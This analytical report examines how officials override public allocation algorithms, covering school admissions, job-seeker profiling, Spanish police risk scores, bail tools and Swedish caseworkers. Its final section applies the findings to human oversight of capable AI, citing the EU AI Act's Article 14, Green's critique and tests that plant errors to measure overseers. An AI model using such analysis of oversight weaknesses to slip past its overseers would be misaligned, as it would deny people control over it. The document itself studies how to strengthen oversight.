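Chicago lets principals make a limited number of exceptions. Its 11 selective high schools had 13,400 applicants for 3,600 places in 2015–16, according to the University of Chicago Consortium on School Research's *Selective Enrollment High Schools in Chicago* (2018). The schools ordinarily admit students using a points formula based on grades and tests. The guide *Selective Enrollment* explains that the top scorers get the first 30% of places. The other 70% are split equally among four socio-economic tiers, which are based on where applicants live, and go to the top scorers in each tier.

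Principals may fill up to 5% of places through another process, called principal discretion. Based on 2015–16 numbers, that would be about 180 places a year across the city. Chicago Public Schools' *SEHS Principal Discretion* says principals must strictly follow written guidelines. Applications open after the first round of offers, and students may apply to only one school, which must have been on their original application. In 2022, students could add a personal statement, letters of recommendation and copies of awards, according to *Principal Discretion Process*.

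These materials can reveal a hardship that the formula ignores, such as a parent's death during the year that counted for grades. They can also help a student with impressive awards or a well-connected referee. Chicago's process therefore seems to encourage applicants to argue from merit as well as need, and principals who want a particular student have some freedom to find a reason to admit them.

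The cap limits the harm from favoritism, because the formula still assigns at least 95% of places. If a principal gives a reserved place to a friend's child, the most likely loser is another student who applied for principal discretion. A chancellor in Washington had no such limit. The open application period also gives rejected students a known way to ask for a place, which Washington did not have in 2015. But the head of the school they are applying to still decides, and may know the family or want something from it.

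### England's appeal panels

In England, parents whose child is refused a place can appeal to an independent panel. English schools usually rank applicants by published criteria such as siblings and distance, so most of these appeals challenge a decision made by rule rather than by random draw. Panels must follow a national code. They first check whether the school applied its admission rules correctly and whether taking another child would harm its education or resources. If taking the child would cause harm, the panel weighs that harm against the family's reasons for wanting the place.

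*Admission appeals in England* (Department for Education, 2026) reports 34,711 appeals heard for entry at the start of the 2025–26 school year. Panels upheld 6,414 of them, or 18.5%. Successful appeals made up only about 0.4% of all relevant admissions. At secondary schools, the success rate fell from 26.3% in 2016 to 19.5% in 2026.

The law generally limits infant classes to 30 pupils, and in these cases an appeal panel can usually uphold an appeal only if the school made a mistake or acted unreasonably. Parents won 8.1% of infant appeals, compared with 26.4% for older primary classes, so many of the successes in older classes probably came from weighing a family's needs against the school's rather than from finding an error. The comparison is rough, because parents may bring different kinds of cases when they know the test is stricter.

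A successful appeal usually adds a child to a full school, so the other pupils and staff share the burden. But as with Fay's extra place, if the school can manage one more pupil, a child higher on the waiting list may miss out because their parents did not appeal.

Location seems to matter too. Panels upheld 32.7% of secondary appeals in the North East of England but only 8.3% in London, and none of the 65 in Haringey, a London borough. London schools may have less room to spare, or the panels there may be stricter, and the national figures do not separate these explanations. The government examines complaints about how panels behave. The Department for Education's *Academies admission appeals complaints review* (March 2026) gives advice on making hearings comply with the code.

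### Need and access to officials

In all these systems, someone has to request an override, just as hospitals have to request exceptions for heart patients. A family that does not know it can ask, or cannot make a convincing case, does not get an override, however great its need.

Access to officials mattered most in Washington in 2015. The chancellor alone decided whether to give places to the few people who approached her, and the conditions for doing so were vague. The best evidence is the contrast between those she helped and those she refused. She refused a mother who wanted her daughter to practise sign language, a reason connected to what a particular school offered, but she helped a senior official and defended this by mentioning officials' pay. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much personal connections improved a family's chances, but they show that need did not decide every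 case.

Directive 103 made need the official criterion and required evidence of it. This probably helps families with a documented medical problem more than families with an equally serious problem but no doctor to write a letter. The directive's larger weakness was that it covered only submitted requests. In the Wilson case, a few telephone calls produced the same result as an approved transfer, and the committee never heard about it.

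England's appeals system offers the best protection against personal influence, because the family does not choose who decides and the panel is independent of the school. It also produces published figures on how often families win, but these do not include families' circumstances, so they can't show whether the neediest families win most often. Parents with the time and confidence to argue at a hearing may well do better. Researchers could test this by comparing how often richer and poorer families succeed when they appeal on similar grounds.

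Independent panels are also slow. According to Rochdale Borough Council's *Primary school admission appeals*, appeals for a September start are usually heard in June or July, after offers in April, and appeals during the school year can take up to six weeks. Spence's office arranged the transfer of the chancellor's child within weeks of the start of term. Parents whose child is unhappy at school therefore have a reason to call an official instead of appealing, if they know whom to contact.

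## Job-seeker grading, police protection and bail as comparisons

School officials override a lottery only when someone asks them to. Job-centre clerks in Poland and police officers in Spain had to confirm or change a computer's recommendation in every case, and they nearly always confirmed it. Bail judges in one American city overrode their tool much more often, and the way the court assigned cases let researchers evaluate their overrides.

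### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I, the most employable, were offered little beyond help in finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for training, subsidised jobs and other programmes, but risked losing all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but had no right to the regular programmes, which made up most of the help available. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

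The software combined facts on file with interview answers. GISWatch reports that each item earned from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant the person was rated less employable. Many questions allowed only one answer from a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 options. People who registered both to find a job and to get health insurance had to choose one main reason, and choosing insurance counted against them. A clerk who had heard the whole story could correct the result by selecting a different profile before approving it.

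Clerks rarely changed the profiles the computer assigned. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites official data showing that they changed fewer than 1%, while researchers who later studied the scheme put the figure below 4%. But clerks sometimes chose the interview answers with the resulting profile in mind. Neither figure includes these cases, because the record showed the clerk agreeing with the computer.

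Clerks had several reasons to leave a profile alone. They had to justify any change, which took time in understaffed offices and made them answerable for the result, while accepting the profile required no explanation. The regulation gave little guidance on what made a good justification. It listed 15 factors, such as readiness to adapt to the labour market, without assigning them weights. Clerks also could not see the scoring formula, so it was hard to tell which answer had put someone in profile III. And a change might not help the client much. In 2011, before the scheme began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any programme, so someone moved to profile II might have been able to apply but found no place available.

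The override rate was only 1%, but clerks did not necessarily like the tool. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, job-centre staff criticised the profiles for limiting the help they could offer, and profiling became routine. Policy-makers intended the tool to limit discretion, so by that standard the low rate was a success. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how they promoted the tool as objective, in contrast to the subjective judgments of frontline officials.

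Nobody can say how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong, because the ministry never defined a correct one. The law required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. The ministry did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so a Polish profile, unlike a neglect score, made no prediction that a researcher could check. Instead, the ministry adjusted the scoring on pilot data until the three profiles held about 20%, 60% and 20% of people, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%.

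The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), a note by a Polish privacy group on its own study from the previous October, argues that the scheme's criteria led to discrimination and calls for more transparency. A court case forced the ministry to disclose the formula. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have decided which personal data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks were checking the tool's results. The government abandoned profiling after the ruling, in June or December 2019 depending on the source.

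### Police protection in Spain

Spain has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire with the woman's answers, and the software returns a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. Spain redesigned VioGén in 2025, and the evidence below concerns the earlier version.

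*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, an organisation that investigates the social effects of technology, found that officers kept the computer's result in 95% of cases. According to the auditors' account, reposted by the AI Incident Database, officers raised the assessed risk in 5% of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. The two figures add up to 100%, so every override was apparently an increase.

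Raising a score can correct a missed danger but cannot free up protection that someone does not need. Allowing only increases is reasonable if missing a danger is much worse than giving needless protection. If it is nine times as bad, as in the earlier example about neglect calls, an officer who raises scores does more good than harm by being right more than 10% of the time. Officers who accepted that ratio would raise scores on fairly slight suspicions. An override rate of 5% looks low for such a policy, unless the software already errs heavily towards caution. The effect of workload is more troubling, since the danger to a woman does not depend on how busy the police station is.

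The public evidence for these figures is thin. Eticas (2024) audited the tool from outside, as part of a project that reverse-engineers algorithms, because the Interior Ministry had refused an internal audit. The ministry told the news site elDiario.es, in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, that the audit lacked rigour because it drew on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. The auditors concede that their sample was not representative. But the ministry's complaint is weakened by the fact that its own records could presumably show how often officers change the score. Professor López-Ossorio, who defended the tool in an ABC News report, did not dispute the general picture. He said that officers with a lot of experience of VioGén "tend to trust the result", and argued that it reduces the bias in their own judgments.

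The most serious criticism of VioGén is that it has rated women as low-risk who were then killed. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports a series of such cases since 2007, out of about 600,000 cases the system had processed by January 2020. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) adds that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked, and that the women interviewed rarely knew an algorithm was involved.

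Deaths among low-scoring women do not by themselves show that the tool ranks danger badly. Suppose 90,000 women have low scores and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal attack, while 1,000 have high scores and a 1 in 500 chance. On average, nine low-scoring women and two high-scoring women would die, even though the tool correctly identified a group at 20 times the risk. Protection, if it works, also prevents some of the deaths that would have confirmed the high scores.

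Judging the officers requires knowing whether the women who died had told them something that the questionnaire left out. AlgorithmWatch reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the software. Such officers would struggle to notice the missing fact. Some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score altogether, because reporting an abuser to the police may provoke them.

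### Why bail overrides can be graded

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Releasing one defendant does not take a place from another, as giving someone a kidney or a flat does. The judge therefore has to be right about only one person, while an official who moves someone up a queue has to be right about both the person who gains the place and the person who loses it. The law also gives the judge a single aim. A housing worker might reasonably favour either the person in most danger or the person who would benefit most, and an auditor who assumed the wrong aim would misjudge the worker.

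Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, who made up about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

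Grading the judges requires knowing how the tool would have done alone, and the selective labels problem hides part of the answer, because judges detained some of the people the tool would have released. Angelova and colleagues fill the gap in three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given score. For each judge, plot the share released against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again.
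2. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how the whole group would have behaved.
3. Repeat for other scores, then compare each judge with the tool at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants.

The alternative is to assume first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have. Under this approach, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

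With the line, the estimate is 90%. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate. It also implies, oddly, that jailed defendants would have been less likely to miss court or be arrested again than those who were released. The rate was about 15.9% among released defendants, but the line gives 14.7% for all defendants if everyone were released.

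The main finding holds up under other checks. Weighting offences by their cost to society changes the figure only from 90% to 91%, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the worst crimes. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of the judges. Luck does not explain the differences between judges, since each judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half fairly well.

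### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the tool. Estimates of each judge's performance are too imprecise to identify them, so Angelova and colleagues compare the judges who very probably did worse than the tool with all the others, who make up somewhat more than 10% of judges.

The two groups overrode equally often, at the same points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar records, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignores. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts trouble well. They were more willing to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict it.

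After weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges cited mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

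That last factor matters because the written report contains nothing about a defendant's finances. When a judge sets bail at $5,000, release depends partly on whether the defendant can pay, so a dangerous person with money may go home while a harmless one without it stays in jail. At the same risk score, the weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges were more likely to order supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions help people stay out of trouble, they explain part of the better judges' advantage, and those judges may be less exceptional at predicting behaviour than they seem.

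Such judges would be hard to pick from their CVs. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and time as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but that estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' behaviour barely changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

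### Kentucky's recommendations and race

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began recommending release without money bail for every low- or moderate-risk defendant. Judges were already receiving defendants' risk levels. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that in the preceding months about 90% of cases had fallen into these two groups, and judges had granted such release in only 32% of them. After the law, the share of these defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the new recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

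The recommendations changed some decisions about money bail, even though the calculation of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that they changed who would take the blame for mistakes. Only mistaken releases are discovered, and a judge who released the defendant on the legislature's advice can share the blame with the legislature, while one who departed from the advice is more exposed to it. Polish clerks faced a similar imbalance because they had to justify themselves only when they disagreed with the computer.

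To separate the effect of the advice from that of the information, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned hardly anything new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This fits the explanation about blame, but judges may also have felt they ought to do as the legislature asked.

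The advice helped white defendants more. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that it raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk groups had fared about equally. Afterwards they were 10 points apart. (The abstract and conclusion of the April 2025 version do not report this difference in the effect of the advice.)

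Most of the difference arose between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their cases. An invented example with two counties shows how this can open a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail, before | Released without money bail, after |
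|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| County B | 50 | 50 | 30% | 30% |

Before the advice, 30% of defendants of each race are released without paying. Afterwards, 60 of the 140 white defendants (43%) and 20 of the 60 Black defendants (33%) are. The pattern in Kentucky is similar. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the advice, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

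Overrides therefore widened the racial gap in Kentucky, whereas in Allegheny County the screeners' disagreements with the score narrowed it. If every Kentucky judge had followed the advice, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk levels differed. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Albright does not test whether the judges who kept setting money bail were wrong about their defendants. An audit that examined each judge separately could find nearly all of them unbiased and still miss most of the gap, which would close only if judges in different counties followed the advice at similar rates.

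## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service can override an algorithm much as bail judges can. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The tool predicts whether a jobseeker will find work without help within six months, and recommends either independent search or a programme such as coaching or training. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so strict and lenient caseworkers see similar people. The table compares Sweden with the earlier cases.

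| System | Form of override | Who decides | Rate | Direction allowed | Approval | Record kept | Who gained | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys, OPOs | Skip patients on the list | OPO staff | 22.6% of transplants in 2024 | None; usually a breach | None before; some review after | Bypass codes, sometimes altered | Patients far down the list, more often privately insured | Recipients did as well; little sign that it saved many kidneys |
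| Kidneys, hospitals | Decline for higher-ranked patients | Transplant hospital | 7.1% by a strict test | Any of its own patients | None | Refusal codes and times | Older patients, after shorter waits | No measurable survival gain |
| Hearts | Raise priority | Hospital, then a board | 32.3% of transplants after the 2018 reform | Up | After the upgrade | Request and vote | Patients of hospitals that request often | Mixed; strongest case in statuses 3 and 4 |
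| Neglect reports, Allegheny | Reject a default | Supervisor or screener | 23–37% of high-risk defaults | Both | Before closing a high-risk report | Score and decision | Racial gap narrower than under the tool alone | Staff compensated for low scores; false alarms unclear |
| Housing, Allegheny | Use a second score | Intake staff | 18% of assessments, mostly required | Up | Unknown | Reason | White clients more often | Unknown |
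| School places, Washington, 2015 | Grant a place | Chancellor | 7 of 10 known requests | Admit | None | Unknown | Officials and acquaintances | Unknown |
| School places, Chicago | Grant a reserved place | Principal | Up to 5% of places | Admit | Unknown | Application | Unknown | Unknown |
| School appeals, England | Add a child | Independent panel | 18.5% of appeals | Admit | Before admission | Published totals | Unknown | Unknown |
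| Job-seekers, Poland | Change a profile | Clerk | Under 1% or under 4% | Both | Unknown | Justification | Unknown | Unknown |
| Job-seekers, Sweden | Reject a recommendation | Caseworker | 13.5% | Both | Committee first, for some changes | Reason, for some changes | Natives got more programme places | Most caseworkers did worse than the tool |
| Police protection, Spain | Raise a risk level | Police officer | 5% | Up | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
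| Bail, one US city | Reject a recommendation | Judge | 18% | Both | None | Bail decision | Unknown | 90% of judges did worse than the tool |

The rates can't be used to rank the systems by how freely officials override, because they are shares of different groups. For example, England's figure is a share of the families who appealed, while the kidney figures are shares of all the transplants studied.

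### Facts the algorithm lacks

Overrides should help when officials know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. Sweden offers an unusually direct test because caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation of job-search assistance from a private firm. When a caseworker told a jobseeker to search alone instead, Rambjer could see whether the jobseeker found full-time work. The last column compares the share of these jobseekers employed within six months with 55.6%, the estimated share if all jobseekers searched alone.

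| Reason for rejecting job-search assistance | Cases | Difference in employment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Receiving help funded by employer and union | 295 | −16.5 |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Jobseeker declined | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers who relied on a new job or good prospects were right more often than chance. The low figures for company board members and people with other help do not necessarily reflect mistakes, because those reasons concern eligibility rather than forecasts. The cases where people declined are more worrying, since a caseworker could have insisted on the programme. The comparison is rough because everyone in the table had been unemployed for at least 180 or 250 days, depending on the date, while the 55.6% figure includes people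 who had just lost their jobs.

These facts did not make overrides useful overall. Only 20% of Swedish caseworkers were better than the tool at choosing who could search for work alone, although 71% were better than random choice. The average caseworker's deviations also lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant. The tool itself classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random guessing, and the agency updated it in April 2023 because of its poor performance.

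A trial in Peru fits the explanation better. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at the environmental enforcement agency lists of cases chosen either by managers or by an algorithm. Using the algorithm instead of managers reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers may have known things about the cases or analysts that the algorithm did not use. But they had no say in the algorithm's lists, so the trial doesn't show how well they would have corrected them.

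Allegheny's neglect screeners also fit this pattern, because they had the caller's account and could look up the records that the faulty software had missed. So do heart doctors with patients in statuses 3 and 4. Bail judges mostly do not, because only the better ones made good use of the information that the tool ignored, so extra facts help only if officials know which ones matter. Angelova and colleagues found that these better judges beat the algorithm on fairness as well as accuracy.

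### How many overrides were right

The break-even formula from the first section applies roughly to the bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers. Both studies compare officials with the tool at the same overall rate of release or independent search. At a fixed release rate, each additional released defendant who misses court or is arrested again means one more defendant who would have done neither is in jail. Accuracy therefore falls by twice the increase in misconduct, with both measured as shares of all defendants.

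Judges released about 83% of defendants, and their overrides raised misconduct among those released by 2.4 percentage points. The overrides therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 × 0.83 × 2.4 = 4 percentage points. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, so if *p* is the share of overrides that were correct, then 0.18(2*p* − 1) = −0.04, and *p* is about 39%.

In Sweden, caseworkers assigned 87.4% of people to independent search, and 1.3 percentage points fewer of them found work than under the tool. The same calculation gives a *p* of just over 40%. Both results are below the 50% needed to break even when the two kinds of error count equally. They are approximate because the published override rates use the tool's actual cut-off, while the accuracy comparisons adjust it to match each official.

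Elsewhere, a missing figure prevents the calculation:

- For kidneys that OPOs place out of sequence, it is how many would have gone unused if the OPO had stayed with the list.
- For kidneys that hospitals redirect, it is how the skipped patients would have done with them.
- For hearts, it is how many exception patients would have died while waiting at their original status.
- For neglect reports, it is what investigators would have found in the reports that supervisors closed.
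- For Allegheny's housing, it is whether the first or second score better predicted later harm.
- For school places, it is how strong a case the children who missed out would have had.
- For Polish profiles, it is any definition of a correct profile.
- For Spanish police, it is how many of the women whose risk level officers raised were in more danger than the software had estimated.

### Who asks and who chooses

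Washington's school placements in 2015 are the clearest case of overrides favouring the well connected. People had to know that they could ask, and the chancellor chose among those who did under vague rules. A patient's chance of getting a heart exception also depends on asking, because some hospitals request them more readily than others. But there is no evidence that hospitals favour patients with connections.

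In open offers of kidneys, an organ procurement organization (OPO) and then a hospital choose who benefits. According to New York Times reporting cited by Becker's Hospital Review, skipping rose partly because clinicians put favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. The higher share of privately insured recipients is consistent with an advantage for better-off patients, but insurance is a poor measure of whether a patient has connections. Gupta and colleagues found that when hospitals chose among their own patients, the recipients were more likely to be white, though the association was very weak.

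The explanation doesn't fit neglect screening, where families can't request an override, even though one can spare them an investigation. It also fits the Swedish results poorly, because natives gained programme places without benefiting from them. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, while caseworkers assigned 15.3% and 12.7% to them. The caseworkers' deviations lowered employment among natives within six months and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

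Officials can also favour some groups without being asked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

England's independent panels prevent families from choosing who decides their case, and Chicago's cap limits how many places a principal can award. Neither system publishes enough about the families to show whether these rules prevent favouritism. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who had equally strong claims but different access to the official, including those who never asked for an override.

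### Workload, targets and blame

Several override rates changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithms' errors. Spanish officers raised fewer risk levels when they felt overworked, and St. Louis caseworkers' choices varied with the number of recently vacated places. Kentucky judges granted more releases when the legislature's advice protected them from blame. In Poland, clerks had to justify a decision only when it differed from the computer's.

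The rise in out-of-sequence allocation of organs is also hard to explain by errors in the ranking. He and colleagues report that about one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018, compared with nearly one in five in 2024. Nobody has shown that the ranking worsened by anything close to that much. New performance targets are one plausible cause among several.

Even when officials choose their overrides well, the override rate need not follow the algorithm's error rate. In Pokharel and colleagues' model of limited overrides, the override rate depends on how the possible gains from overriding are distributed. Suppose two caseworkers each have one override to use within two weeks. For the first, gains of 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely. For the second, nine cases in ten offer a gain of 1 and one in ten offers a gain of 11.

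The average gain is 2 for both caseworkers, so each should override in the first week only for a gain of at least 2. The first caseworker will override two times in three, and the second caseworker one time in ten. Doubling all the gains would double the threshold and leave both rates unchanged. A low rate can therefore mean that a caseworker is saving overrides for rare emergencies, and the rate alone doesn't show how much good the overrides do.

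Allegheny's neglect screeners are the main exception to this explanation, because they did respond to errors, or at least to the family history that the errors had hidden. Sweden's 2023 update of its tool could be another test. If caseworkers respond to the tool's mistakes, they should have deviated from it less once it improved. Rambjer's data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether this happened.

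### Defaults and approval steps

A recommendation that officials can ignore without consequences may change very little. Rambjer describes an earlier experiment by Behncke and colleagues in which a random group of employment caseworkers received a statistical tool. The caseworkers followed its recommendations so little that the researchers found no significant effect on employment.

Kentucky's recommendations had more effect, probably because they came from the legislature. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed most among reports scored in the high-risk range, where the default applied, which also fits the idea that defaults and approval steps change behaviour. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a report deserved the high-risk flag, screeners were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, so the default can't explain everything.

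Two trials show that a tool can change results without a default. Grimon and Mills found less harm to children when Colorado teams could see a score. They suggest making algorithms simpler, so that staff have more attention for other information, rather than building elaborate ones to counteract human bias. In the Peruvian trial, adding a suggested completion date to a case raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

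In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance and had to give a reason for moving someone out of it, but they could make other changes at their own discretion. They rejected 9.3% of recommendations that someone look for work alone and 53.7% of recommendations for a programme. The low first rate fits the explanation that such requirements discourage overrides, but the second is high given that the programmes included job-search assistance, which the agency strongly advised caseworkers not to reject.

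The Swedish rates are imperfect evidence because they combine job-search assistance with intensive support, which caseworkers could reject freely. Rambjer also had to infer some assignments from whether a programme started within three months, so a late start could look like an override.

An approval step can also fail if the reviewers approve almost everything, as the heart boards do, or if staff avoid it, as staff in Washington did when they moved the next chancellor's child.

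### Tests of override rules

None of the studies of these systems compares similar officials with and without a duty to give reasons. Poland and Sweden both required reasons for some overrides, yet their override rates were very different, so the requirement alone probably doesn't explain Poland's low rate. In Sweden, the reasons let Rambjer see which kinds of override worked. But staff wrote 86% of them as free text, and someone had to classify more than 2,700 entries by hand. A short list of reasons that separates forecasts from eligibility and personal preference would make classifying them much easier.

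The best evidence on prior approval comes from the national liver board. After it began reviewing requests before upgrades took effect, decisions did not slow down and deaths did not rise. But this before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the timing, because the board and its guidance were also new. A hospital network could test the timing by randomly assigning non-urgent requests to review before or after the upgrade.

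There is even less evidence for giving officials feedback on outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners traditionally received no such feedback. HRSA now produces reports for OPTN on how often each OPO departs from the list, but these can't show whether a particular kidney would have gone unused if the OPO had followed the list. Feedback on single cases could do harm. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker bail judges became stricter with unrelated defendants. Regular summaries of many cases, including successful releases, would be less likely to provoke this reaction.

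Routine audits of US organ allocation are at the proposal stage. The OPTN board discussed them in January 2026, together with mentoring for OPOs. A random audit would be most informative if it covered accepted recommendations as well as overrides. A second official could decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision, and the auditor could compare both decisions with the algorithm's original output. This would reveal errors that nobody challenged and could catch Polish clerks who chose answers to produce the profile they wanted, both of which an audit of recorded overrides alone would miss.

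## What this implies for human oversight of more capable AI

Governments and AI companies often promise that a person will be able to correct or stop an AI system. The record of public allocation algorithms gives some reason to doubt that promise. The argument goes like this:

1. Officials override simple public algorithms badly, or hardly at all.
2. They do so for reasons that apply to most people who supervise machines.
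3. Those reasons will be at least as strong when the AI is more capable.
4. Nothing else will catch the errors that the supervisor misses.
5. Therefore a "human in the loop", someone who must approve the system's output or can reverse it, will be a weak safeguard for more capable AI.

The claim about officials is true of only some of them. Bail judges and Swedish caseworkers mostly did worse than their tools would have done alone, but Allegheny's neglect screeners compensated for many scores that were too low. Polish clerks and Spanish police officers rarely overrode anything, and nobody knows how many of the results they accepted were wrong.

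An overseer can also be wrong in most overrides and still be a good safeguard. If 95 of an overseer's 100 interventions each caused a needless hour's delay, but the other five stopped an AI system from wiping a hospital's records, the hospital should still keep the overseer. The bail and Swedish studies measure ordinary accuracy, so they are weak evidence about how well people catch rare disasters.

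### A legal duty and Green's objection to it

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment, policing and public benefits. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

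The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover most public allocation systems. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the date and says some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

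*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) argues that such policies do harm. People mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them, so the algorithms' errors and biases remain. The policies also give agencies a false sense of security, a reason to adopt flawed systems and a way to avoid blame for the results. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and would require evaluation and democratic approval before they adopt it.

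It is hard to test whether oversight duties lead agencies to adopt worse systems, because the answer depends on what the agencies would have bought without those duties. Article 14 also does less to justify a flawed system than Green's argument suggests. It directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so appointing an overseer does not excuse a developer from those requirements. Removing the power to override would also leave a system's errors in place. If Allegheny had required its screeners to follow the faulty scores, the software fault would have done more damage.

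Article 14 is weaker on whether oversight works in practice. It requires that people be enabled to oversee the system. A developer might try to satisfy this with a clear interface and a training course. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on developers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough for an official who has only five minutes for each case.

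An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine accepts that people are often poor supervisors and proposes that the AI Act require tests of human oversight. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, likewise complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

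Testers could plant wrong recommendations among ordinary ones, intercept them before they affect anyone, and count how many the overseers catch. They would also have to count how often overseers reject sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If overseers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%.

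### Experiments with human overseers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

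If that pattern holds, human involvement will reduce accuracy in more tasks as AI improves. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker systems than today's. They also measured overall performance, and a team can score worse overall while catching more of the most important mistakes.

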